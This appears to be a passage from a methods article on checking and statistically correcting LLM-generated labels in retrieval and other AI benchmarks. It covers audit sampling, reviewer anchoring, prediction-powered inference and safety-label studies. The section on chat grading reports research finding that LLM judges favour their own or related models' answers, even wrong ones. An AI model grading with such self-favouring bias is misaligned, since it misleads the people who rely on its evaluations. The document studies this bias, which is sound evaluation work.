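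Many reviews cover only the documents labelled relevant, which are fewer and more interesting to read. Such a review can find false positives but not relevant documents that were labelled irrelevant. On the real queries of TREC 2023, checking every passage that GPT-4 labelled relevant would have uncovered its 1,969 false positives but none of the 993 relevant passages it missed. A random sample of 100 passages that GPT-4 labelled irrelevant would have contained about nine or ten of the missed passages.

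Documents outside the pool have no labels to sample, and almost all of them are irrelevant. The plan therefore adds documents that other search systems rank highly, preferably systems that didn't contribute to the pool. If reviewers find relevant documents among these, the benchmark is incomplete, though they can't tell from the number found how many more there are.

### The MRMR audit

*MRMR* audited its finished benchmark by checking the top results of one model, Ops-MM-Embedding, for knowledge questions and for calculation problems, where the system has to find the right theorem.

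| Task | Documents checked | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 120 | 3 | 0 |
| Theorem | 120 | 4 | 3 |

They concluded that label noise is insignificant. The rates are low, but the Wilson intervals for the false negatives run from 0.9% to 7.1% for knowledge questions and from 1.3% to 8.3% for theorems. The intervals would probably be wider if they accounted for errors that cluster by query.

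Only documents labelled relevant can be false positives, so the 120 documents are also the wrong denominator for the false positive rate. Knowledge questions have about two such documents each. If the audit covered the top ten results for 12 questions, it included at most about 23 relevant labels. Even with no errors found among 23 labels, a false positive rate of up to 12% is plausible. The three false negatives would also make up about one in nine of the relevant documents for those questions, which is more serious than 2.5% suggests.

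Checking one model's top results was a sensible way to look for missed documents, but it can't find those that the model ranks low. A text model that read descriptions of the images scored higher on the benchmark overall, so checking its top results too might have found more. Because the makers had already discarded the ambiguous documents, the audit is weak evidence of how accurately GPT-5 and the annotators would label a typical set.

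### Why reviewers should grade blind

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

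A language model's grade is probably a stronger anchor because it is usually plausible. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of crowd workers who saw labels suggested by an LLM, raises the concern that people will confirm plausible suggestions. If the resulting labels are then used to evaluate the same model, it will look more accurate than it is. A lenient model would also pull the reviewers' grades upwards. In *NormasTCU*, every LLM used the "irrelevant" grade less often than any human expert did.

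TREC's 2024 RAG track tested two ways of assisting assessors. In both, GPT-4o first removed the passages it graded 0, which shrank the pools by about 40%. For 29 queries, the assessors graded the remaining passages without seeing GPT-4o's grades. For another 30, they received the remaining passages grouped by those grades. The table shows how closely the ranking of runs by nDCG@20 under the assessors' labels matched the ranking under GPT-4o's.

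| How assessors worked | Queries | Tau, mean over single queries | Tau, average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 27 | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o removed passages | 29 | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4o removed passages and its grades were visible | 30 | 0.718 | 0.867 |

On single queries, agreement was highest when assessors saw the grades. Anchoring would produce this result even if the labels were no better. Part of the rise is automatic, because any passage that GPT-4o removed counts as irrelevant in both sets of labels. The three groups also contain different queries, and some may have been easier to agree on.

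The fairest test of anchoring compares 0.616 with 0.718, since the two procedures differ only in whether the assessors saw the grades. This difference could be due to chance, judging by how much tau varied when Upadhyay and colleagues resampled the queries. The larger difference between 0.553 and 0.718 probably isn't. The assessors also changed many of the grades they saw. Of the roughly 600 passages to which GPT-4o gave its top grade, they lowered 182 to a 2 and four to a 0. They raised 75 other passages from 1 to 3.

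Upadhyay and colleagues instead conclude from the experiment that human help brought no obvious benefit to justify its cost. Rankings based on assisted labels were no closer to the fully manual ranking than the ranking based on GPT-4o's labels alone was.

However, this comparison puts the assisted labels at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's ranking and the manual ranking used the same 27 queries, while the assisted rankings used other queries, which lowers agreement even if every label is correct. Assistance could therefore have helped even though agreement was equal. The experiment also tested only whether assistance improved system rankings, while a review is meant to check whether individual labels are correct.

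Experts should grade every document blind rather than edit a model's labels, because seeing a label first can compromise their independence. They can correct oversights after seeing the benchmark's label, but the error rate should be based on the blind grades and the third expert's decisions, with any later changes recorded separately. A language model used as a second reviewer should also grade blind, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* warns that earlier scores compromise an LLM judge's independence.

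### Automated audits

Language models can also look for defects in a benchmark, at much lower cost than experts. Wang and colleagues (2026) built an auditing tool from two agents, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. One agent downloads a benchmark and lists the question, reference answer and grading code for each task. The other reads these files and reports problems, citing the file that shows each problem. A problem is major if it makes the task practically impossible to understand or grade fairly, and minor if an expert could work around it.

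The tool audited 34,285 tasks from 168 AI benchmarks in nine fields. It reported a major problem in 25.7% of tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%. Auditing cost about $0.60 per task on average, so 300 queries would cost around $180.

The researchers checked 56 major reports by hand to see how many were correct. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. With a sample of 56, the true rate of full confirmation could plausibly be between 60% and 83%.

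They also used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to test how many known problems the tool finds. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 problems. Using records of earlier attempts at the tasks, the tool found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. On BixBench, a biology benchmark, it found 15 of 24 known problems, while BenchGuard, a similar tool from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), found 13.

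For retrieval, the audit covered 2,210 tasks from eight benchmarks. It reported major problems in 17.1% of them and only minor ones in another 21.1%. The rate of major problems ranged from one task in 500 on C-SEO Bench to 28% on HawkBench and MMDocRAG, with FreshStack at 14%. About 57% of the problems concerned the evaluation rather than the question. Wang and colleagues attribute this to multi-part answers, which require complicated grading by rubrics or LLM judges.

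None of the 56 reports checked by hand came from these eight benchmarks, so the tool's accuracy on retrieval is unknown. If 73% of its major reports were correct there too, about one task in eight would have a confirmed major problem. The tool checks for conflicts between a question, its reference answer and its grading code, but its instructions don't include searching the collection for relevant documents that lack labels. Such missing labels are among the most damaging errors in a retrieval benchmark.

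An automated audit is therefore most useful for finding suspicious queries before the experts start. The experts can check the flagged queries in addition to the random 50, but should keep the two groups separate, because adding flagged queries to the random sample would make the benchmark look worse than it is. Checking only the flagged queries would miss every problem the tool overlooked.

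## Correcting benchmark scores with a small human-labelled sample

Builders can also use the blind grades from an expert review to correct a benchmark's scores. If the reviewers labelled a random sample, their grades show how far off the LLM's labels are on average, and the builders can remove that bias from a score based on thousands of LLM labels. The correction adds some random error because the sample is small.

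### Inverting the judge's error rates

A builder who knows the shares of relevant and irrelevant documents that the judge accepts, *s* and *f*, can solve the earlier equation for observed precision to get the true share *p*:

*p* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

On the real queries of TREC 2023, GPT-4 labelled 26.9% of the passages relevant, with *s* = 0.652 and *f* = 0.173. The corrected share is 0.096/0.479 = 20.0%, the same share the assessors found. The match is exact only because *s* and *f* were calculated from these same passages, whereas a benchmark builder would estimate them from the human-labelled sample.

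Medical researchers have long used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

The correction is unreliable when few items are positive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled three of the other 94 as similar, so *s* is 0.871 and *f* is 0.032. If GPT-5.4 labelled 5% of a large set of pairs as similar, the formula would lower this to about 2%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with an *f* from 1% to 9%, and any *f* above 5% would make the corrected share negative.

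### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't need *s* and *f*:

corrected score = mean LLM label on all documents + mean of (human label − LLM label) on the sample

If the LLM's labels are 7 points too high on the sample, the correction subtracts 7 points from the full score. Survey statisticians know this as the difference estimator. It is unbiased however poor the LLM is, provided that the sample is random and the LLM's labels don't depend on it. Its variance is

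σ²(LLM) / *N* + σ²(human − LLM) / *n*

Here *N* is the number of documents with only LLM labels, *n* is the number in the human sample, and σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. LLM labels are cheap, so *N* can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The precision then depends on how much the human-minus-LLM difference varies across documents.

GPT-4's labels on the TREC data differ from the assessors' too often for this correction to help. They differ on 20.8% of the passages, and each difference is 1 or −1, so the mean squared difference is 0.208. Subtracting the square of the mean difference, 0.068² = 0.005, leaves 0.203, so the corrected estimate has a variance of 0.203/*n*. The share of relevant passages in the human-labelled sample is a more precise estimate on its own, with a variance of 0.200 × 0.800/*n* = 0.160/*n*.

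Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the LLM's labels a weight λ:

corrected score = mean human label on the sample + λ · (mean LLM label on all documents − mean LLM label on the sample)

With λ = 0 the LLM labels have no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is the simple correction. When *N* is very large, the variance is lowest when λ equals the covariance of the human and LLM labels divided by the variance of the LLM labels. GPT-4 and the assessors agreed that 13.1% of the passages were relevant, so the covariance is 0.131 − 0.200 × 0.269 = 0.077. The variance of GPT-4's labels is 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.197, which makes λ about 0.39. The variance of the corrected score falls to (0.160 − 0.077²/0.197)/*n* = 0.130/*n*.

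Suppose reviewers label 200 passages from this pool, with the following invented results.

| | Reviewers: relevant | Reviewers: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: relevant | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4: not relevant | 15 | 125 |

The reviewers called 21.5% of the sample relevant. GPT-4 called 30.0% of the sample relevant, but only 26.9% of the whole pool, so the sample probably contains slightly too many relevant passages. The weighted correction therefore lowers the human figure by 0.39 times this 3.1-point difference, or 1.2 points. The table compares the methods. The true share is 20.0%, and the margins are calculated from the variances for the full data.

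| Method | Estimate | Variance | 95% margin with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 21.5% | 0.160/*n* | ±5.5 points |
| Inverting *s* and *f* | 14.5% | 0.70/*n* | ±11.6 points |
| Simple correction | 18.4% | 0.203/*n* | ±6.2 points |
| Weighted correction | 20.3% | 0.130/*n* | ±5.0 points |

The weighted correction needs about 163 human labels to be as precise as 200 human labels alone. This reduction of roughly a fifth is modest given the 14,251 LLM labels used. These figures assume unlimited LLM labels, but having only 14,251 makes almost no difference. They also assume that the assessors were right and that each passage in the sample was drawn independently at random. If reviewers label several passages per query, all the margins of error will probably be wider.

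Inverting *s* and *f* performs so badly because the formula uses the human labels only to estimate the error rates and ignores how many passages people called relevant. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this method always has a higher variance than the simple correction. For yes-or-no labels, they find that the best-weighted correction is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Estimating *s*, *f* and *p* together by maximum likelihood also reduces the variance to 0.130/*n* on the TREC figures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained version of this approach that can also allow for a judge being less accurate on some kinds of output.

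The builder has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the weighted version's advantage is certain only for large samples. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* proposes a method that is guaranteed to need no more human data than conventional evaluation, even in small samples.

GPT-4's labels are more useful when all four grades are kept, because merging them discards information, such as the difference between a 0 and a 1, that helps predict the assessor's grade. In the TREC data, the average grade is 0.72 from the assessors and 1.02 from GPT-4. When estimating the assessors' average, the simple correction saves 4% of the human labels and the weighted one saves 30%.

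### Correcting retrieval metrics

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, apply the simple correction to a system's DCG@10 score rather than to the share of relevant passages in a pool. They treat each query as one observation, calculating the system's DCG from LLM labels for every query and also from human labels for a small random sample of queries. They then correct the LLM-based average over all queries by the average difference between the two scores on the sampled queries. Sampling whole queries also accounts for label errors that cluster by query.

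The LLM judge was Flan-UL2, an open Google model from 2023 that is weak by current standards. The table shows DCG@10 on TREC's Deep Learning data for three ways of ordering BM25's top 100 results. DCG can exceed 1 because it is not divided by the ideal ranking's DCG, and here a relevance grade of 3 counts as a gain of 7.

| Order of results | LLM labels | Correction needed | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
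| BM25 | 12.93 | −4.68 | 8.25 |
| LLM's own ranking | 23.73 | −10.92 | 12.81 |
| Best order under human labels | 17.44 | +1.56 | 19.00 |

The LLM's ranking scores higher than the best possible ranking when the LLM's own labels are used, which is the circularity problem again. Correction can fix this, but only if each system gets its own correction. Subtracting BM25's correction of 4.68 from all three scores would leave the LLM's ranking in first place.

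Oosterhuis and colleagues then built a 95% confidence interval for BM25's score 500 times, each time with different human-labelled queries, and counted how often the interval contained the true score. With human labels alone, they needed at least 40 queries for the interval to contain the true score 95% of the time on the Deep Learning data, and about 100 on TREC's Robust collection. With the simple correction, they needed fewer than 20 on the Deep Learning data and fewer than 40 on Robust.

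Part of this large apparent saving comes from wider intervals, which contain the true score more often. On the Deep Learning data, the corrected intervals were wider than those from human labels alone, roughly as expected from GPT-4's figures. On Robust, they were about equally wide and more reliable, which is a real gain. The experiment didn't include the weighted version, which should do better on both collections.

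A second method in the study, based on conformal risk control, gave narrower intervals. It starts from the probability that the LLM assigns to each grade. It shifts these probabilities towards higher grades and recalculates the score to get the upper end of the interval, and does the same with lower grades to get the lower end. The human-labelled queries determine how large the shifts must be. Because the shifts apply to individual documents, the method can also give an interval for a single query, which prediction-powered inference can't do. It requires access to the model's probabilities, or repeated labelling to approximate them.

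Oosterhuis and colleagues conclude that as few as 30 human-labelled queries are enough for either method. For DCG@10, this means at most 300 human labels per system. The normalised version, nDCG@10, needs more labels because the ideal DCG depends on every relevant document in the pool, including those the system missed.

To compare two systems, a builder can apply the same correction to the difference between their scores on each query. If the interval for the corrected difference excludes zero, the sample supports the ranking.

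### ARES

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, use prediction-powered inference to score chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. ARES gives each chatbot three scores: whether the retrieved passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant to the question. It works in three steps:

1. FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google model, writes questions and answers from the document collection. ARES keeps a question only if a search with it returns the source passage first. For counterexamples, it pairs questions with wrong passages and answers.
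2. These examples train three small judges, one for each score.
3. The judges label each chatbot's output, and at least 150 human-labelled examples correct the resulting scores.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that ARES needs 78% fewer human annotations than evaluation by annotation alone, whereas weighting saves only a fifth on the TREC data. A likely reason is that ARES uses one human-labelled set for all the chatbots, while conventional annotation covers each chatbot's output separately. Sharing the set is safe only if the judges make the same mistakes on every chatbot.

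The main test could hardly have revealed a problem with sharing. It used nine mock systems, made by mixing correct passages and answers with wrong ones, with success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. All nine failed in the same way, because their wrong passages and answers were drawn at random from the same article or another one. Real systems fail in different ways, and a wrong passage returned by a keyword engine is much harder to recognise than a random one.

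ARES also uses the human-labelled set to decide when to stop training the judges. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the model to be independent of the sample, because a judge tuned on some examples tends to look more accurate on them than elsewhere, which makes the correction too small. Choosing when to stop training probably biases the correction only slightly. Trying 40 prompts on the sample and keeping the best could bias it more, so a builder should tune the prompt on one set of human labels and correct the scores with another.

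### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, ask how many human labels a judge can save at best. For yes-or-no scores, they show that no unbiased method does better than the weighted correction when the human sample is random. Even with unlimited LLM labels, the judge multiplies the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

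where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For GPT-4 on the TREC data, ρ² is 0.187 and the factor is 1.23.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is a proof that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, so the factor can't exceed two. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge is right about only 88% of its answers. Because the judge makes more mistakes than the chatbot, at least half of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually correct, so those marks are a poor guide to which answers are really wrong.

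For relevance labels, where most documents are irrelevant, the condition for the limit of two is met if at least half of the judge's "relevant" labels are wrong and the judge is right about most documents overall. GPT-4 just meets this condition, since NIST's assessors rejected 1,969 of the 3,830 passages it labelled relevant.

A better judge can get past the limit. In the next table, the share of relevant passages stays at 20% and the judge's error rates vary.

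| Relevant passages accepted | Irrelevant passages accepted | Agreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17% | 79% | 19% |
| 80% | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| 90% | 5% | 94% | 67% |

The number of human labels saved depends on how strongly the judge's labels correlate with human labels, not on how often the two agree. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with high agreement may save none.

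In their experiments, the savings mostly stayed below the limit. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor was always below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Dorner and colleagues add that in earlier applications of prediction-powered inference, the effective number of human labels rarely rose by more than 50%.

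The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task being judged. In retrieval, judging could be much easier when the judge has a full narrative and labelled examples, but not when the system reranks with the judge's own model and prompt.

### Choosing which documents people label

In a random sample, most of the human labels go to documents that the LLM has already graded correctly. Several methods instead ask people to label the documents whose LLM grades are doubtful. Saha and colleagues describe one by Takehi and colleagues, which trains a regression on a few human grades to estimate how reliable each LLM label is. People then label the documents on which the LLM's confidence is low, and the rest keep their LLM labels. Raw confidence was almost useless for finding the errors of the small models that Yu and colleagues tested, so the regression needs to find some pattern that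 raw confidence doesn't show.

*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) starts from the ranked lists that teams submit, before any labels exist, and splits the documents between human assessors and an LLM to make the most of limited human effort. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues study how many human annotations it takes to check an LLM judge in fields such as medicine, where each annotation is expensive.

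Selective labelling can improve the labels, but its human labels are not a random sample, so the correction has to weight each group by its size, as in a review that samples each grade separately. Suppose a judge has low confidence on 200 of 1,000 documents and high confidence on the other 800. People check 80 of the low-confidence documents and find that the judge accepted 20 too many, or 25%. They also check 40 of the high-confidence documents and find that it accepted two too many, or 5%. The judge's score is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 points too high, while the plain average over the 120 checked documents would suggest 18.

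The weighted figure is valid because people checked a random sample of each group. If they had checked only the unsure group, they would have missed the 4 points that come from confident mistakes. So a builder who wants to focus on doubtful documents should still give every document a known, nonzero chance of selection.

### When the correction fails

Any sample chosen for convenience has the same problem as the unweighted average. Error rates are likely to be unusual among documents on which several judges disagree, queries that an automated audit flagged, and the top results of one system. The confidence interval does not reflect the resulting bias, because its formula assumes a random sample.

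A new kind of system can make a good sample obsolete. For example, the judge accepts 17% of the irrelevant results from the system with a true precision of 0.60, and 30% of those from the system with a true precision of 0.50. The observed precisions are 0.458 and 0.475. If a builder corrects both with *s* = 0.65 and *f* = 0.17, the better system gets 0.60 and the weaker one 0.64. The order is still wrong, and dividing by *s* − *f* roughly doubles the gap.

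Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged answers to MMLU-Pro questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, *s* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, little better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In simulations where *s* − *f* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

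Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each system, and the difference between systems with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that shared rates are safe to assume, because a small sample can miss a difference that matters. Drawing part of the sample from each finalist's own results is more dependable, and many documents will count for both finalists.

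Changing the judge's model has a similar effect, because some models are too lenient and others too strict. If the true share of relevant documents in a pool is 20% and a lenient judge calls 27% relevant, the right correction is −7 points. Applying that correction to a strict judge's 15% would lower it to 8%. The human labels remain valid, so the builder only has to run the new model on the sampled documents and recalculate the difference. At GPT-4o's price of 0.17 cents per label, labelling 500 documents costs less than a dollar.

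No correction covers documents that had no chance of entering the sample, such as relevant ones outside the pool.

Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected score. If NIST's assessors had missed one in ten of the relevant passages and made no other mistakes, the true share on the TREC queries would be 22.2%, but every method above would still be estimating 20.0%. Having the same assessors label more passages would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Dorner and colleagues point out that crowd workers' labels can also be biased and need correction, as a model's do. A benchmark builder who can afford only a few expert labels can therefore use them to correct a larger set of cheaper labels from crowd workers.

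## LLM labels in other AI evaluations

Language models also grade chatbot answers, check them for unsafe content and review research proposals. The checks developed for relevance labels apply to these tasks too, but a correct label is harder to define. A relevance label depends mainly on whether a passage contains any part of an answer. A generated answer can be half complete, or correct but badly sourced, and two good answers may share few facts. Experts can also reasonably disagree about whether an answer is safe or a proposal is sound.

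### Generated answers that cite sources

The task closest to retrieval is grading systems that find passages and write a report citing them. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the judges of such reports. It contains reports from the RAG, RAGTIME and DRAGUN tracks at TREC 2025. The DRAGUN reports help readers decide whether a news article is credible. A judge scores every report, and the benchmark compares the resulting ranking of systems with the track's official ranking. It collects the judges' scores before the official scores are public, so the models can't have seen the official scores in training.

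The first tests used two open models from 2024. For RAG and RAGTIME, the models graded whole reports from 0 to 3 with UMBRELA's prompt, and for DRAGUN they used a prompt about credibility. A baseline without an LLM combined BM25, query-word matches and report length. Each cell gives Kendall's tau, then the top-weighted τ_AP.

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME, coverage of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
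| No LLM | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.08 | 0.38 / 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.44 |

These values are much lower than those for retrieval. Ranking retrieval systems by UMBRELA's labels with Llama 3.3 70B, a similar model, gave a tau of at least 0.86 on the 2019 Deep Learning track. On the RAG track's reports, the best tau was 0.51, so about a quarter of the 1,275 pairs of systems changed order. On DRAGUN, the program without an LLM had the highest tau, although it ordered the systems near the top less accurately than both models did.

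Part of the drop probably comes from giving a whole report a single grade. Nearly every report is on topic, but the RAG track's official score depends on how many essential facts a report contains. A report can also state a fact correctly but cite a passage that doesn't support it. So Farzi and colleagues combined UMBRELA's grade with Llama's labels for whether each cited document supported the sentence that cited it. On RAGTIME's official measure of both coverage and support, this raised Qwen's tau from 0.47 to 0.58, but Llama's stayed at about 0.53.

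RAGTIME's higher values don't show that the judges agree with people, because the official scores also came from an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B. Farzi and colleagues suggest that this is why Llama 3.1 did slightly better than Qwen there, but that explanation is doubtful, since Qwen did better once the check on citations was added. More worryingly, Llama 3.1 reproduced the official ranking on sentence support with a tau of only 0.47, even though it used the official scoring tool's own prompt for checking citations. The two versions also averaged their results differently. If such small changes can reorder a quarter of the pairs in the ranking, it's even more important to record the full model, prompt and calculation for a published score than for a relevance label.

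### Chat grading and preference for a model's own answers

Many evaluations of chatbots have no documents to check against, so an LLM judge chooses the better of two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish this method. GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. The study also found that LLM judges could favour the first answer or the longer one. Some seemed to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be sure.

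Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found clearer evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from other text. When further training made models better at this, they also favoured their own text more.

An LLM judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. If a judge picks its own answer in 60 of 100 pairs and people pick that answer in 52 of the same pairs, only the difference of eight is evidence of bias. Even those eight could be correct choices if the questions are hard and people missed mistakes in the other answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They found that much of the stronger models' preference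 for their own answers was justified, but that models still tended to favour their own answers when these were wrong.

The preference can extend to related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues found that judges favoured models trained on text generated by the judge or a related model. Benchmark builders will find this hard to rule out, since developers often train on other companies' model outputs without publishing the details.

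The bias towards LLM rankers seems to come from shared judgments about relevance, but a chatbot can also benefit from a writing style familiar to the judge. Using a judge from another company may remove only part of this advantage, so it helps to compare the judge's choices with people's separately for each chatbot, as it does when correcting retrieval scores.

### What safety evaluations check

Safety evaluations often use an LLM to judge whether a response is harmful. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found that organisations use different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts. These differences make their results hard to compare. Published agreement figures are also hard to compare, because they may refer to quite different labels.

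Three papers from 2026 illustrate this: Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, and Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*

| Paper | Question for people and LLMs | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadwater and Broadwater | Is this response a safety failure? | 200 | 80%, kappa 0.60 |
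| Hong and colleagues | Does this paper propose a benchmark? | 100 | Kappa 0.88 |
| Barrios and Barrios | Does this answer warn of a risk? | 100 | 94% and 96% |

**Unsafe responses.** One author, trained on the grading rules, labelled the 200 responses without seeing GPT-4o mini's labels. On the rules' three-level scale, the annotator and the model agreed only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. The annotator gave the worst grade to 57 of the 77 responses that the model placed in the middle. Merging the two lower levels into "failure" removes most of these disagreements, so the model's labels are more useful for counting failures than for measuring how bad they are. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed.

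The check also doesn't measure how often GPT-4o mini's failure labels were wrong in the full experiment, which is the error rate that matters most for the paper's conclusions. GPT-4o mini labelled 90 of the 200 checked responses as failures, and the annotator confirmed 73 of them (81%). In the full experiment, it labelled only 7.5% of responses from the chatbot Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.6% of those from Gemma 3n as failures. The 200 responses must therefore contain far more failures than a random sample would, so the 81% doesn't apply to the rest.

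The experiment looked for rare failures by sending each of 5,694 prompts to a chatbot five times, then 150 times in a separate run. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if no response failed in the first run but at least one did in the second. Because the judge labels 150 responses per prompt in the second run, wrongly flagging just one safe response in 4,000 at random would make 3.7% of prompts with only safe responses count as hidden failures. The reported rate for Gemma is close to that, at 3.8%.

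Random false alarms can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt's content partly predicted whether it would fail. But a judge that regularly misreads responses on certain subjects would produce the same pattern. Reading the flagged responses for Gemma's 214 hidden failures would do far more to settle the question than reading another 200 mixed responses.

**Papers about benchmarks.** In a literature review, GPT-5 nano read the titles and abstracts of 413 papers and discarded 112 that didn't seem to propose a benchmark. One researcher labelled a random 100 of the 413 for comparison. The model's labels agreed with the researcher's with a kappa of 0.88 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.99), and the model found 99% of the papers that the researcher had marked as proposing a benchmark.

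The check supports using GPT-5 nano as a filter. People then read the 301 papers it kept and removed 11 that didn't propose a benchmark, so its false positives didn't affect the review. If it missed 1% of the benchmark papers, the review lost about three, perhaps one of them about the safety or security of AI agents.

The review's main finding came from a later step, so the kappa is not evidence for it. Of the 80 benchmarks left at the end, 61% give no safety or security requirements. Another 24% give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the term. In such cases, an LLM judge and a human annotator must each supply their own definition, and a low kappa may mean only that they chose different ones.

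**Warnings about dangerous scenes.** The third paper examines benchmarks in which the same request can be harmless in one scene and dangerous in another. For example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Three LLMs decided by majority vote whether each answer contained a warning. Two people who didn't see the votes agreed with the majority on 94 and 96 of 100 answers, and with each other at a kappa of 0.98.

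The individual judges differed much more. For answers from one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, GPT-6.1 Sol found a warning in 65% of answers about dangerous scenes and 55% of answers about safe ones. Claude Opus 5.5 found one in 45% and 31%, respectively. The measured share of answers with a warning therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the labels from all three judges support the paper's conclusion that the model warns only slightly more often when a scene is dangerous.

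Even perfect labels for warnings wouldn't show that a benchmark's "safe" and "unsafe" labels measure whether a model understands danger. In MSSBench chat, the safe photographs came from a standard image collection and the unsafe ones from the web, where images tended to be larger. A rule based only on whether the longest side exceeded 640 pixels got 82.3% of the labels right. It matched or beat six of seven commercial models, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 88.4%.

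Barrios and Barrios released 88 pairs of scenes with matching image sizes, on which the rule is right half the time, no better than chance. In another benchmark, HoliSafe, the wording of the request was often enough to identify the unsafe cases without the picture. A synthetic query that repeats its passage's words creates a similar shortcut. Rechecking the labels wouldn't reveal these shortcuts, because every label can be correct and still be easy to guess for the wrong reason. The recheck of MSSBench also covered only 20 labels, so even if it found no errors, the benchmark's error rate could be as high as about 14%.

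### Judging research proposals

Research quality is harder still to label. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and write a second version of each with one methodological flaw, such as a baseline that gets less tuning. The median edit changed 2% of the text. In each of the resulting 1,858 pairs, a model had to choose the sounder design.

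Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Order still affected other recent models. Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was correct in both orders for only 43% of pairs. Models often identified the flaw but then treated it as acceptable because the design was common practice or its choices were described in detail.

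In practice, a reviewer usually has one proposal and no better version to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each proposal alone, the original got the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did worse scoring proposals alone than comparing them side by side, by 4 to 19 percentage points. As with relevance labels, models are more accurate when they compare two items than when they grade one.

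Some of the errors come from the benchmark itself. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%), based on a review of 210 pairs by people with graduate training in machine learning. Among the pairs that three leading models all failed, only 66% were valid. The benchmark's builders had also removed pairs that were easy for some models, which tends to raise the share of wrong labels among the rest.

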